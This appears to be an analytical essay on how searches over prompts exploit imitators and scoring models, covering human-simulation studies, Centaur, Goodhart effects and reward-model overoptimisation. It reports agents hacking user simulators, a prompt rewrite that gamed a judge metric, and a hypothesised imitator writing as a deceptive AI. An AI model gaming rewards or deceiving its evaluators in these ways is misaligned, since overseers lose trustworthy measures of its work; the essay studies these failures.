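Adaptive data analysis deals with errors that arise by chance in a sample and that new records from the same population would expose. Some errors in an imitator or a scoring model are of this kind, but others are systematic. If reviewers generally overrate confident plans, a scoring model trained on fresh reviews will overrate them too. Noise in its scores would slow the search, but the search would still favor confident plans. The theory's guarantees also concern averages over the original population, and a team that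 keeps rewriting its query may end up with queries outside it.

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, show that a search can fit human data perfectly and still fail in a slightly different situation. They used a game in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. In an earlier experiment with 108 students, most requested 17 or 18. GPT-4o chose 19 in 87% of runs when it played without further instructions.

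The researchers then searched for a mixture of prompts that would reproduce the students' choices. They tried four sets of candidate prompts. One described levels of strategic thinking, such as how many steps ahead a player reasons about the opponent. The other three were historical figures, Myers-Briggs personality types, and ten prompts of the form "You always pick N". They fitted each set to the basic game only, then tested it on two variants with different payoffs, played by other students. The table shows the KL divergence from the human choices, where lower is better.

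| Prompts | Basic game (used for fitting) | "Costless" variant | "Cycle" variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Historical figures | 2.16 | worse than no instructions | worse than no instructions |
| Personality types | 2.36 | worse than no instructions | worse than no instructions |
| "You always pick N" | 0 | worse than no instructions | worse than no instructions |
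| Levels of strategic thinking | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The "always pick" prompts earned a perfect score because there was one for every possible choice, and a mixture of them can match any distribution of choices. The prompts contain nothing about why people choose as they do, so the choices they produced stayed the same when the payoffs changed. Testing them on held-out players would not have revealed the problem, because those players had played the same game. Manning and Horton describe the problem as overfitting to the whole process that generated the data.

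In four new games with 955 participants, the strategic prompts also reduced the divergence by at least 53% in every game compared with GPT-4o without instructions. The researchers then drew 1,500 games at random from a family of 883,320 and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the strategic prompts gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as the model without instructions did.

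Manning and Horton wrote the "always pick" prompts to illustrate overfitting, so the experiment doesn't show how often an unrestricted search would find prompts that overfit as badly. When the search used historical figures and personality types, it found nothing that fitted even the basic game well. They still expect problems with larger searches, because a vast number of different prompts produce the same behaviour in one setting, and a search through all of them might keep finding ones that fit there and fail elsewhere. They therefore limit the candidates to prompts based on a theory before they start to optimise.

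### An agent that adapted to its simulator

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence of a search exploiting an imitator. They trained language-model agents to carry out tasks for customers, such as changing a booking, while following the company's rules. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the customer. The agent's messages act as queries to this simulated customer, and reinforcement learning makes messages that led to reward more common. A program calculated the reward by checking how close a database was to the correct final state, so the agent could not earn reward with a persuasive conversation alone. However, it could earn more than it deserved if the simulated customer made the task easier than a real one would.

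To test for this, the researchers trained two agents from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with a version of the customer that differed only in temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. At 0.1 the customer nearly always gives its most likely reply, while at 1.0 its replies vary more. The researchers then tested both agents on a benchmark of customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and with a different model, GPT-4.1.

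The agent that trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and learned faster. Its test performance stayed high with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, but with GPT-4.1, its score on retail tasks peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent that trained with the more varied customer earned lower rewards during training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 remained stable or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

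Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking. They suggest that an agent can learn phrasings that get extra hints or favourable replies from one model. The curves would also fit a milder explanation, in which the agent exploited no error but practised with one very predictable customer until it lost skills it needed for others. Transcripts from before and after the peak could help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, rising training reward came to indicate better performance only with the training customer.

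A simulator is probably easier to exploit at low temperature because the same message gets the same reply. If a phrase raises the reward, the agent can easily detect this and build on it. At higher temperature, a trick has to work against a range of replies. This randomness resembles the noise that Dwork and colleagues add to their answers, but it comes with no comparable guarantee. It also exposes the agent to more kinds of customer.

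The paper's main result warrants some caution for the same reason. Its best agent completed 79.5% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 40.7% for the model before training. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both tests, as it had during training at temperature 1.0. The 80.0% listed for GPT-5 comes from tests with a different customer model, GPT-4.1. Some of the trained agent's gain may therefore depend on being tested with the same customer model it trained with. The temperature experiment suggests that this effect is not large at 1.0, but the researchers did not test either agent on people.

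### How common are exploitable irregularities?

A search can only exploit irregularities that the model has, and alignment writers disagree about how many to expect. In the fictional dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a pessimist, Doomimir, argues about this with an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir claims that a messy task has no unique solution, so the function that training finds will have "all sorts of weird squiggles", which are inputs that look typical to the model but not to people. He thinks they become deadly when a powerful AI optimises over them.

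Simplicia answers that learned solutions are less arbitrary than this suggests. The systems word2vec and FastText were trained on different text with different code, and the lists of numbers they use to represent English words look nothing alike. But the two systems look almost the same when each word is described by its similarity to a shared set of other words, which suggests that language determines most of the solution.

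This is good evidence about typical words but weaker evidence about queries found by search. The imitator in the 20-choice example agrees with the expert on 1,048,575 of 1,048,576 queries, so the two would look identical in any comparison of averages. Simplicia's other favourite case, addition on a clock face, is stronger in this respect. Small networks trained on some of the sums learn a method that also works on the rest. A 113-hour clock has only 12,769 sums, so a researcher can rule out hidden failures by checking every one, which nobody can do for questions to an expert.

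She also points out that networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits even when each correct label comes with twenty noisy ones, and infers that mistakes in human ratings should reduce performance only slightly. But the digit result holds only if the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. If reviewers tend to make the same mistake about a certain kind of plan, the most common rating will be wrong, and a scoring model that learns to predict it accurately will repeat the mistake.

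She notes that adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a network misclassify them, often correspond to features that help the network predict but that people don't notice. That makes the irregularities less mysterious and suggests that further training could remove them. But a feature that a network relies on probably affects its output by degrees, and a step-by-step search needs that kind of gradual effect.

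Simplicia brings up a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right-hand end of a level because the coin had always been there during training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still ran to the right. She doesn't find this alarming, because placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of training episodes is enough to prevent it. Doomimir later uses the example against her, asking whether she could have named the failure in advance. He expects thousands like it inside a large language model. The example shows that such failures occur, but not that there are thousands of them. Simplicia asks for empirical evidence that training on good behaviour won't produce it, and Doomimir says he has some just before a mail carrier rings the doorbell.

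Their dispute is mostly about how many irregularities there are, which would be enough to judge the risk from a blind search. For a guided search, the number matters less than whether the score rises as the search approaches an irregularity. A model with thousands of isolated failures could be safer against a guided search than a model with one failure that the search gets closer to each time the score improves.

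## How does the imitator fail on the questions that search finds?

After forty rewrites, the team has a page of instructions and a plan with a high predicted rating. If the plan is bad, there are four possible reasons. The page may be so unlike the questions the expert's students asked that her recorded answers hardly constrain what the imitator writes, which is extrapolation. She might have said she didn't know, but the imitator wrote a confident plan, which is confabulation. The wording might have led the imitator to write as someone else. Or the expert might have written the same bad plan herself, in which case the imitation succeeded and the mistake is hers.

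The right fix depends on why the imitator fails. If the team recorded more of her answers to pages like this one, the imitator would extrapolate less, but it would also copy her mistakes more exactly.

### Differences that appear without any search

Imitators already differ from people on ordinary tasks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used a benchmark in which an AI agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks, and ran 31 language-model simulators on the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

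The simulated customers were politer and more forthcoming than real people. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. A person might open by asking for help with a return under the name Sarah, while a simulator would give a full name, an email address, an order number and the date of purchase. People sometimes told the agent that its answer was ridiculous, whereas simulators tended to politely suggest trying something else. An agent that does well with these simulated customers has had little practice with vague or impatient ones.

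A realistic success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic. Four models trained specifically to simulate users or human-like behaviour gave the agent lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complex role-playing instructions. The human participants were also playing a role, so customers with real money at stake might behave differently from both the participants and the models.

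The simulators' ratings also differed from people's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the rating scale. This matters when a simulated person supplies both the answers and the proxy score.

In *ODYSSIM*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the gap to the training that makes models helpful, which pulls them towards a single agreeable assistant's style. They took a model without that training, trained it on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, and then applied reinforcement learning. On the customer-service tasks, the model scored 93.2 out of 100 for reacting as people do, close to the 93.5 that separate groups of people scored when compared with one another. But this score compares overall rates of things like emotional words and changes of approach, so a simulator could do well on it while expressing annoyance at the wrong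 moments.

### When few human answers constrain the output

The expert's 20,000 answers show how she plans with a student's budget, but in the team's final query the budget is large. She might hire more annotators, repeat an old experiment on a larger scale or question whether money would help, and her recorded answers are compatible with all three. She would decide by thinking about the problem, while the imitator has to extend patterns from the small-budget answers. Two imitators with the same training loss could extend those patterns differently.

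In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models simulate people when the rules of an experiment change. They used three families of economic games. In the public-goods games, players decide how much to pay into an account that benefits the whole group. In the bargaining games, three players trade chips without knowing what the chips are worth to the others. The third family extends the shekel-request game that Manning and Horton used.

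For each family, the researchers built short behavioural profiles from the records of earlier players and gave them to the model. They then compared its choices with those of new players under new rules. A score of 0 means the simulation did no better than an uninformed baseline, such as random choice, and 100 means it matched people about as well as a second group of people would.

| Profile given to the model | Public goods | Bargaining | Money requests |
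|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 40.5 | 12.2 |
| One behavioural feature | 65.5 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| All available features | 62.5 | 53.1 | 70.8 |

Without a profile, the model was no better than the baseline at predicting how efficiently groups would cooperate. The most useful feature for this prediction was how sharply a player cuts contributions after others behave badly. Predictions about one family of games were sometimes worse with profiles from another family than with no profile. Human data can therefore guide an imitator on new questions, but only if the data capture something that still matters for those questions. The scores also somewhat overstate how well the money-request simulations did, because they pool several games, so a simulation could get the overall mix of requests right while assigning them to the wrong games.

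Centaur is a more ambitious attempt to build an imitator that works in new settings. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments, then tested it on experiments outside the training data. The table converts their results into the average probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to people's actual choices.

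| New experiment | Centaur | Llama without this training | Specialised psychological model | Equal guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| A slot-machine task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% | 33% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available | 20%, if there were five options |

The first two results are good evidence that Centaur can handle moderate changes, but the third is weaker evidence than it looks. The reasoning problems came from the American law-school admission test, which normally offers five options. If these problems also had five, Centaur predicted people's answers slightly worse than giving each option equal probability would have, even though it improved on Llama.

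### The dispute over Centaur

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur follows the instructions in its prompt. An earlier preprint, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, had found that Centaur still predicted people well after crucial information was removed from the instructions. But Centaur might have inferred the task from what remained, so Liu and Ding made more drastic changes to the prompts for the four tasks where it predicted people best. They either deleted the instructions, replaced them with an instruction to always output the letter J, or deleted everything except the record of the participant's key presses.

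Centaur still predicted people's responses better than the specialised psychological models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two of the four when it was given only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their responses, and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

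The result with key presses alone supports the point about cues. The instruction to always output J is weaker evidence, because each prompt still contained the choices of a person who had followed the original instructions and would often have pressed another key. Anyone who reads that a participant must always press J, and then sees him press I several times, should stop expecting him to obey. A better test would look at Centaur's first choice, or let it continue from its own choices.

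Centaur also predicted people best with its original instructions, so it uses them to some extent. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* misreports the replacement instruction as an order to choose option A, but includes a sensible outside opinion from Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute. He thinks four tasks are too few to refute the wider project but enough to shift the burden of proof.

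In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur continue from its own choices. In one task, a player chooses between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap halfway through. A model that predicts the player will repeat her last choice will be right on most trials. If the same model plays the game itself, it may stay with the first machine long after the swap.

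Centaur showed some of this weakness. It predicted the recorded choices better than Llama did, but adapted less reliably to the swap when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched. The recorded choices came from a simulated learner, so this task by itself doesn't show a difference from people.

A second task did use human data. It tests whether people explore unfamiliar options more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't reproduce this effect when it ran on its own choices. Binz and colleagues had run it on the same task and reported rewards and a level of exploration similar to people's. Both may be right, because the two groups calculated different statistics and an imitator can match people's average reward while missing the pattern the experiment was designed to reveal.

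The team has the same problem when its imitator writes a plan in several steps, because each paragraph then follows the imitator's own text rather than the expert's.

### Answers where the person would have none

In one rewrite, the team might ask the expert to build on "the pilot results you mentioned in spring", although there were none. The imitator has no memory of the spring to check, but it has learned that questions worded like this usually get answers, so it may invent results. This is confabulation, a fluent and confident answer given without the knowledge it implies. People confabulate too, but in this case the expert would ask which results the team meant.

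The imitator may be more likely to confabulate because the expert's records contain only questions she answered. If she didn't know the answer to a student's question, she may have sent no written reply or told the student in person to ask a colleague. The imitator would then have few examples of her saying she didn't know.

Selection can remove these admissions even when the imitator copies the expert perfectly. Suppose the team asks for the probability that a plan will succeed. 95% of the time, the expert would say that she doesn't know, and the other 5% she would give a number. The imitator does the same. If the scoring model scores any number above an admission of ignorance, the highest-scoring of a hundred answers will contain a number 99.4% of the time. The selected answer is just as likely to contain a number if the expert would never give one but the imitator mistakenly does so 5%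 of the time.

If the scoring model gives confident answers higher scores, a search over questions will also favour phrases such as "do not ask for clarification" and "give exact figures", which make admissions of ignorance rarer in every sample.

The customer-service study indirectly measures how readily simulators express doubt. People used words of uncertainty in 7.3% of their messages, GPT-4o in 14.6%, and UserLM-8B, a model trained on the user's side of real chats, in only 3.0%. UserLM-8B also used words of certainty about ten times as often as people did. But hedging isn't the same as admitting ignorance, since GPT-4o sometimes sounded unsure whether it wanted to return an item when its instructions left no doubt. To measure confabulation directly, researchers would need to ask people questions they can't answer, put the same questions to models playing those people, and compare how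 often each admits not knowing.

### A different author

Twenty thousand answers are too few to learn English from, so the team would have started with a general language model, trained on text by a vast number of authors, and then trained it further on the expert's answers. The resulting model usually answers like the expert, but an unusual query may still make it answer like someone else.

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and his co-authors, analyses this problem by treating a language model as a predictor that infers which circumstances probably produced the text so far, then predicts what would come next in those circumstances. Its example is a request for an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, such a game most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer.

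The same reasoning applies to research plans. Assume that, before reading the query, the imitator gives a probability of 0.1% that the author is an AI system and 99.9% that it is the expert. The query then implies that the plan is extraordinarily good. If the expert writes a plan that good once in 10,000 attempts and the AI system once in five, the probabilities become

AI system : expert = 0.001 × 0.2 : 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 2 : 1

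The imitator should now write as the AI system about two-thirds of the time. An ordinary request, which the expert and the AI system could meet equally well, would have left that probability at 0.1%. The team keeps using its search to request better plans, which may keep making the imitator less likely to write as the expert.

The imitated author can change without becoming more capable. Hubinger and his co-authors gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the title as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The new title changed the kind of document the model was writing, but nothing suggests that it gave the model more knowledge. A scoring model might still score the introduction that promised a solution higher.

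An implausible query may also look like fiction, a joke or a prompt written to test a model. If the team pastes in the previous round's best plan and asks for improvements, the imitator may continue in the plan's machine-written style. Even without a search, UserLM-8B sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent when it was supposed to be the customer.

Hubinger and his co-authors are most worried about requests that hardly any human could meet. If a query implies that someone will publish a full solution to alignment within a year, a predictor might treat a deceptive AI trying to manipulate its readers as the most likely author. The predictor could then imitate the manipulation, and even an imperfect imitation could be dangerous. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator of human text can write only what a human author would, but this is less reassuring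 if the training text includes work by AI systems.

This account assumes that the model behaves like a predictor, and Hubinger and his co-authors are unsure whether that remains true after reinforcement learning. They also point out that, given an excellent plan, the predictor might still predict a human author, but one from a world where human alignment research is further ahead. Their evidence from actual models is mostly anecdotal. In one example, GPT-3.5 ended an article about AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", but its training as an assistant may have made this more likely.

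The same idea suggests another reading of the Centaur dispute. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur performs the same task in every experiment, completing a story about another agent. On that view, the order to output J is one more line in a story about a participant, and what the participant does next is better evidence than the order of how the story continues.

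### Mistakes the person would make too

The expert may habitually underestimate how long it takes to recruit participants. An accurate imitator will do the same, and its plans will fail for the same reason as hers. This is a flaw in the plan but not in the imitation, because an imitator that allowed enough time would be less like the expert, even though it would be more useful to the team.

If plans with short schedules get higher ratings, a search can make this mistake much more common. A more accurate imitator wouldn't prevent this, because even a perfect one would respond to the wording exactly as she does.

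Binz and colleagues report that Centaur shared a human weakness in economic games. In the original study, people playing these games had to predict the choices of either another person or an artificial agent, and they did well with people and badly with the agent. In the same games, Centaur predicted people's choices correctly 64% of the time and the agent's 35% of the time.

Other human limits are harder to copy. O'Grady (2025), a news article, reports critics' complaints that Centaur recalls too many digits and responds faster than any person could. An imitator can also make the same kinds of mistakes as people, but at a different rate. In a card-sorting test where the rule changes without warning, people sometimes keep using the old rule or lose track of the correct one. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur made both errors substantially more often than people did.

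### Asking the expert the same question

The team can investigate the cause by sending the expert the same page it sent the imitator, without showing her the imitator's plan. It should compare her answer with several unselected answers from the imitator. If it used the best of a hundred instead, any difference might come from the selection.

| Expert's response | Imitator's unselected answers | Likely cause |
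|---|---|---|
| A plan with the same flaw | Have the flaw about as often as hers | Her own mistake, copied accurately |
| "I don't know", or a request for clarification | Confident plans | Confabulation |
| A sound plan | Flawed plans that vary widely or continue familiar patterns from her records | Extrapolation |
| A sound plan | Flawed plans in a voice or role that isn't hers | A different author |

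The last two causes are the hardest to separate, because an imitator can extrapolate consistently in the wrong direction. The team could remove the demand for an exceptional plan and state that the expert is the author, without changing the technical question. If the imitator's answers then resemble hers, the original wording had probably made it predict a different author's answers. If they remain wrong, the team could train it on her answers to similar technical questions and see whether that helps.

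A single answer from the expert can also mislead the team. If she makes a certain mistake one time in five, her plan has an 80% chance of not containing it, and the team may wrongly blame the imitator for making it. Asking her the same question a hundred times won't solve this, because she will remember what she wrote. The team could instead write ten different questions that each invite the same mistake. If she has a one in five chance of making it on each question and her answers are independent, there is an 89% chance that she will make it at least once.

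## Is this the same as Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law covers only part of the problem. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, in work on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone relies on them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law applies directly when the team selects plans by predicted rating, because the rating becomes a target. But the team also relies on the imitator answering as the expert would, and a search over queries can undermine that even if the ratings are perfect.

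### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial effects.

A regressional effect occurs with any inexact score, because a plan with a very high score probably has both high quality and a lucky error. Suppose true quality averages 50, errors average zero, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A plan that scores 80 then has an expected true quality of 65, because on average half of its 30-point lead over the average plan is error. The team should expect the plan to be worse than its score suggests, but the highest-scoring plan is still the best choice. With heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring plan may no longer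 be the best choice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the top-scoring options.

An extremal effect occurs when selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between score and value no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. If the team's reviewers rated plans of one to five pages, and the longer ones were usually better, the scoring model might keep adding points for length at forty pages.

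Selection alone can produce both of these effects. A causal Goodhart effect requires an intervention that changes the proxy without changing what it used to indicate. Suppose the expert lists ways her plan could fail only when she has thought hard about it, and the scoring model gives such lists extra points. If the team samples a hundred answers to its plain question and keeps one with a list, it probably gets a careful plan. But if it adds "list the ways this could fail" to the query, every plan has a list, and the list no longer distinguishes careful plans from careless ones. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk abstract, makes the general point that even when a proxy correlates with its target, improving the proxy may not keep improving the target as optimisation gets stronger.

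An adversarial Goodhart effect requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example, possibly a legend, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. A query search usually involves no such agent, and it can find an adversarial example even if nobody wants the model to fail. Hubinger and his co-authors fear that an imitator could begin to write as a deceptive AI. Such an imitator would be an exception if it worded its plans to get past the team's selection.

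| Kind of effect | Best-of-N selection on one query | Adaptive query search |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Yes | Yes |
| Extremal | Only if extreme answers turn up among the samples | Yes, and the imitator may also fail on extreme queries |
| Causal | No | Yes, if a rewrite produces what the scoring model looks for without its usual cause |
| Adversarial | Only if another agent anticipates the selection | Only if another agent anticipates the selection |

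If the team merely picks the best-scoring question from the expert's old mail, it selects without intervening, so it avoids causal effects.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a response to an earlier version of this scheme, calls "adversarial" too broad to be useful and questions whether the original law was about regressional effects. The second objection matters here because if every difference between a score and the true value counts as Goodhart's law, nearly every failure of an imitator under selection does too, and the name explains little about what went wrong.

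### Separating the errors

It helps to split the difference into parts. Take one query, and let m be the imitator's answer and h the expert's. Write S for the proxy score and V for true value, both on a scale from 0 to 100. To leave out the luck of sampling, each quantity below is an average over unselected answers. Then

S(m) − V(h) = [S(m) − V(m)] + [V(m) − V(h)]

The left side is the score of the imitator's plan minus the true value of the plan the expert would have written. The first bracket is scoring error, the ordinary Goodhart effect on outputs. The second is the change in value caused by imitation error. It is negative if the imitator's plan is worse than the expert's, and it can be zero even if the two plans differ.

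Both answers are to the same query, so the equation leaves out a third possible loss. The expert may write a worse plan for the searched query than she would for the plain one.

Suppose the expert's plans and the imitator's are both worth 60 on the plain question, and the scoring model rates them correctly. The table gives invented results after forty rewrites.

| Scoring model | Imitator | S(m) | V(m) | V(h) | Scoring error | Value from imitation error | Change in the expert's own plan |
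|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Perfect | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 | 0 | +15 |
| Flawed | Perfect | 85 | 50 | 50 | +35 | 0 | −10 |
| Perfect | Flawed | 80 | 80 | 55 | 0 | +25 | −5 |
| Flawed | Flawed | 90 | 30 | 50 | +60 | −20 | −10 |

When both models are perfect, the score equals the true value of the expert's own plan. The search then moves only to queries she would answer better, and none of the three losses can occur.

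Even with a perfect imitator, a flawed scoring model can leave the team worse off. In the second row, the search has found wording that leads the expert herself to write a plan worth 50, which the imitator reproduces faithfully and the scoring model scores too highly.

In the third row, the scoring model is perfect, so the search keeps an imitation error only if it improves the plan. The team gets a plan worth 80, which is better than the expert would have written for either query. The error is a problem only if the team wanted to know what the expert would say.

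When both models are flawed, the scoring model's mistakes determine which imitation errors the search keeps. A perfect imitator would raise the plan's value from 30 to 50, still below the original 60, while a perfect scoring model would raise it to 80. These numbers are invented, but a search with perfect scores can't end below its starting point, whatever the imitator does. However, a team with perfect scores would hardly need an expert it could trust, because it could take candidate plans from anywhere.

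The two brackets can also cancel. If S(m) and V(h) are both 70 but V(m) is 30, the score matches the value of h, a plan the team doesn't have.

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect is broad enough to include the second bracket too, with the imitator's answer as a proxy for the expert's. But the two errors need different checks. Careful new reviews of the imitator's plan would reveal the scoring error but not the imitation error, which the team can measure only by asking the expert.

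### When the imitator's verdict is the score

The team could drop the separate scoring model and paste each plan into a query that asks the imitator how the expert would rate it. It would then search for the plan with the highest rating. The plan is now part of the query, and the imitator's answer is the score. If m(x) and h(x) are the ratings that the imitator and the expert give plan x, then

m(x) − V(x) = [m(x) − h(x)] + [h(x) − V(x)]

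The first bracket is imitation error, which is now part of the scoring error. The second is the expert's own misjudgement. In this special case, query search is ordinary optimisation of a learned proxy, the usual setting for research on Goodhart's law in machine learning. Reward models are imitators of this kind, since developers train them to predict which of two answers a person will prefer and then use the predictions as scores.

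*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures the first bracket by itself, because the judgement of its "gold" reward model counts as correct by definition. Proxy models trained on fewer than about 2,000 of the gold model's comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. More data would not shrink the second bracket, which is the expert's own error.

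Gao and colleagues also infer that regressional effects with well-behaved random errors cannot explain why the gold score eventually fell.

A search can go wrong even when its aim is better imitation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model that rated code quality from 1 to 5, and a second model that rewrote the first model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. Engineers rated 15 of the 54 code directories for this reference set, and a model tuned to their scores rated the rest. In an early prototype, one rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The first model then returned prose without ratings, and the software filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Because 3 was close to the human average, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the rewrite.

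### Optimising weights, selections and prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to optimise a language model against a score: training its weights, selecting among its answers and rewriting its prompt. It is a single-author preprint with no new experiments on models, so it mainly offers short arguments and worked examples.

One argument is that best-of-N selection can move the distribution of answers only so far in KL divergence, but limiting a prompt's length does not usefully limit how much behaviour changes. One added line can change a model's answers greatly, and a long addition may hardly affect them. The best-of-N limit also does not cover the change that comes from rewriting a query.

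Directly limiting the KL divergence gives only a weak guarantee. If scoring errors span a range of width M, moving d nats from the original distribution changes the average error by at most M·√(d/2). At 2 nats this bound equals M, the largest possible change, so it no longer rules anything out. For long answers, best-of-N reaches 2 nats with about 20 samples.

Wahi also shows that a greater distance does not always mean greater exploitability. For example, a model might give each of three outputs with probability 1/3. All three are worthless, but the score gives the second 1 point and the others none. The average overrating therefore equals the probability of the second output.

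| Distribution over the three outputs | KL divergence from the original | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (original) | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The distant distribution has moved away from the overrated output, while the nearby one has moved slightly towards it. So an odd-looking page of instructions may be harmless, while a familiar page with one changed phrase may be harmful.

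A larger example has five outputs, which the original model gives with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, so the model's average true value is about 0.31. Wahi tries two flawed scores. Score A overrates the two rarest outputs, and score B overrates the most common output, which is worthless. The table shows the average true value as optimisation gets stronger. The example uses simple formulas in place of real training and prompts, which are too complicated to calculate exactly.

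| Method | With score A | With score B |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection | Rises to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 | Falls from the start |
| Flexible reweighting (in place of training) | Rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | Falls from the start |
| Limited reweighting (in place of prompts) | Ends at 0.60 | Ends at 0.04 |

With score A, best-of-N peaks at eight samples. At a hundred, its average is 0.29, slightly worse than with no selection. The limited method ends up with the best average because it can't concentrate on the rarest output. With score B, the same limit doesn't help because the overrated output was already common.

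The evidence from a real system comes from Wahi's production work, in which a language model checked contract clauses for violations and a judge model compared its written reasons with those of human reviewers. One prompt revision that adopted the vocabulary the judge favoured raised the share of reasons that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but didn't change precision in identifying defects. This looks like a causal Goodhart effect, since the prompt supplied the wording that had signalled good reasoning, but not the reasoning itself. The size of the jump is harder to interpret because the test sets with written reasons contain 9 to 19 cases each, and no single set of that size can produce both percentages. Wahi must therefore have pooled several sets or counted different numbers of cases before and after the revision.

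### Is filtering milder than reinforcement learning?

In December 2022, alignment researchers argued over a related comparison, between reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and prompting or filtering. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people, or a reward model standing in for them, rate highly. Filtering means sampling many answers and keeping those that score well, so best-of-N is one form of it. Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, did not think RLHF was a worse way to get helpful behaviour than either alternative.

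A commenter, davidad, disagreed. Human raters prefer an impressive confabulation to "I don't know". But in ordinary text, the features that impress them, such as careful-looking reasoning, often occur with features that matter, such as consistency. Filtering preserves that correlation because it doesn't change the model, whereas reinforcement learning does change the model and can teach it to produce the impressive features alone.

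Buck replied that developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. The ideal result of such training is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(S/β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. This reweights the original answers, as filtering does, so Buck saw no general reason to expect worse causal effects from it. In Buck's view, which method does more harm at a given score depends on how the scores relate to true value.

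LawrenceC, another commenter, pointed out that the penalty handles very large scoring errors badly. For example, a model might produce a million ordinary sentences, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one bad sentence mistakenly scored 100,000, all equally likely. Picking at random from the sentences that score above 99 returns the bad one about once in 10,000 draws. Under the formula, β must exceed about 7,200 to keep the bad sentence's probability below one half. The best ordinary sentence is then only 1.4% more likely than the worst, so the training barely favors the better ordinary sentences.

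Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built an example that supports davidad's view. Their toy model divides a fixed amount of weight among three modules. The first makes answers both true and persuasive, the second makes them only true, and the third makes them only persuasive. Filtering the model's answers for persuasiveness also raises their average truth. Training the model for persuasiveness instead puts all the weight on the most persuasive module, and if that is the third, average truth drops to zero. Paul Christiano objected that the result comes from a built-in limit on the model's abilities, which prevents its answers from becoming truer and more persuasive at once. Marks himself doubted that the example explains the failures people observe, since those also occur with best-of-N filtering.

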